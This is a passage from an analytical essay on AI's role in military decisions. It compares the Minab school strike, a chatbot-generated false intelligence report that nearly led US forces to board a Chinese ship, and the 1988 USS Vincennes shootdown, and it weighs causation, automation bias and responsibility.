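| Did anyone ask for a deeper check of the intelligence? | Central Command's vetting requests |
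| Did the pace matter? | Earlier drafts of the strike plan, and the time reviewers spent on the file |
| Would the 2019 note have changed what Maven displayed? | A replay with the note added |

The vetting requests could be especially revealing, because a replay would show only what a reviewer would have seen. American doctrine allows commanders to order an extra check of the intelligence behind a target, but doesn't require it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but reporters could not find out whether anyone had ordered the check. If someone did and the site passed, the people who vetted it were partly responsible for the failure.

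The investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

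Until the Pentagon publishes something, the lack of a Maven log showing the school as a suggested target is not evidence that Maven didn't suggest it.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a case with a much shorter path from computer to decision. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that circulated in the US military that spring. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) sets out what CNN's sources said had happened:

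1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

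They called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The whole account comes from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN's report.

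If the sources are right, it is fairly easy to connect the chatbot's output to the alarm. Officials prepared to board the ship because of a specific claim, and investigators can trace that claim from the chatbot's answer to the report. The officials stopped the operation when they stopped believing the claim, although the ship was still there and the war was still going on, which suggests that the claim had prompted the operation. In Minab, nobody corrected the error in time to see whether a correction would have stopped the strike.

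The test is imperfect because the officials may have learned something else in those last hours. It also doesn't show what the analyst would have concluded without a chatbot. In 1993, before such tools existed, American officials wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A person reading the 2026 manifest without AI help might have made a similar mistake.

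Investigators could test this by giving the same manifest and intercepts to several analysts who don't know about the incident. If nine out of ten saw nothing suspicious, the chatbot would deserve most of the blame for the false claim. They could also run the chatbot repeatedly on the original input to see whether it makes the same mistake rarely or nearly every time.

The second use of AI, to format the report, may also have mattered. Officers are used to trusting reports in the official format, so somebody might have questioned a page of chatbot output sooner. A human clerk could have formatted the report just as convincingly, but might also have asked where the claim came from.

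### Did it almost start a war?

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war." *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) repeats the claim in its headline and attributes it to the report. This is a separate counterfactual claim, with much weaker evidence than the claim that the chatbot caused the alarm.

For a war to start, officials would have had to miss the error, the boarding would have had to turn violent, and the two governments would have had to let the violence grow. Suppose the chances were 50%, 20% and 10%, each given the one before. The chance of war was then

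$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and someone who thinks China would have felt bound to retaliate could reasonably estimate higher ones. A 1% chance of war between two nuclear powers would be more than enough reason to forbid unchecked chatbot reports, but most people would not say that a war with a 1% chance "almost" happened. As with Petrov's false alarm, several people could still have stopped the escalation.

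The *Yinhe* incident is somewhat reassuring because nobody fired a shot, even though American forces followed the ship for weeks, inspectors found none of the chemicals, and China demanded an apology. But the inspection took place in a Saudi port with China's agreement. Landing armed troops on a Chinese ship in the middle of a war would have been much more dangerous.

It also matters why the officials looked again. If they always check the source of a report before boarding a foreign ship, the error was unlikely to get through, but if they checked only because one officer happened to have doubts, the United States was lucky to catch it.

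### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship. About seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, shot the plane down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. His crew had told him that it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

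The ship carried a combat system called Aegis, which gathered radar and other data, displayed it to the crew and recorded it on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which compared the tapes with the crew's statements.

| | What the crew believed | What the tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A military code linked to F-14s | A civilian code |
| Height | Falling | Rising throughout the flight |
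| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Route | Outside the commercial air corridor | Inside it |

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought sailors under great stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. An operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport, so the military code it picked up probably came from a plane on the ground.

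Crootof says instead that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter, and that a main cause of the incident was automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. That may explain why nobody removed the F-14 label once it was on the screen. But in Fogarty's account, the label came from a sailor's misreading, and the crew believed the plane was descending when Aegis had recorded it climbing. If they had deferred to the computer about that, they might not have fired.

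Even so, the system's design could have contributed. The displays gave the height as a number, so a sailor had to compare one reading with the next to see whether the plane was climbing. The large screens the captain watched didn't show height, and Fogarty recommended looking at ways to improve them.

Later analysts suggested another explanation for the false reports. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the flight, and the old number had passed to a distant American plane that was descending. A sailor who typed in the old number would have seen a plane losing height. This would explain the reports well, but nobody has proved that it happened.

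A smaller American ship nearby, USS *Sides*, did not have Aegis. Its captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he had watched the same airliner climb and judged that it was no threat. Two crews watching the same aircraft can rarely be compared, but this comparison is a poor test of whether the crew would have shot down the airliner without Aegis, because the *Sides* was not in a gun battle.

Critics of the official account have mostly focused on the minutes before the plane appeared. Carlson thought the *Vincennes* had been too aggressive. In 1992, *Newsweek* and ABC News reported that the ship had been inside Iranian waters while chasing the gunboats, and accused the navy of covering this up. Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer in 1988, denied a cover-up. If Rogers had kept his distance, the airliner would probably have passed safely, whatever his crew believed about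 it. O'Connor notes that the later investigations, including *Newsweek*'s, blamed human error.

The tapes could not settle that argument, but they corrected the first public account. On the day of the attack, Crowe told reporters that the plane had been descending outside its corridor. Fogarty's report, which the Pentagon published the next month, showed that Crowe was wrong on both points. Without the tapes, investigators would probably have believed the several sailors who sincerely remembered the plane diving.

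The table applies the four questions about the bank closure to the three incidents.

| | Minab | Chinese ship | USS *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the decision cause the outcome? | Yes, if the missile was American, as officials say | Nobody boarded the ship, and whether a boarding would have led to war is a guess | Yes |
| Did the system's output cause the decision? | Unknown, though a faster pace may have put the strike in school hours | Very probably, if CNN's sources are right | In part: the crew trusted a false label but not the correct height |
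| Was the output good when the system gave it? | Unknown, but the target data was years out of date | No, the chatbot misidentified the cargo | The recorded data was right, but the displays made it hard to read |
| Who is responsible? | The Pentagon has published no finding | No public finding, but the analyst circulated an unchecked claim | Fogarty blamed mistakes by the crew, and critics blamed the captain; in 1996 the US agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability |
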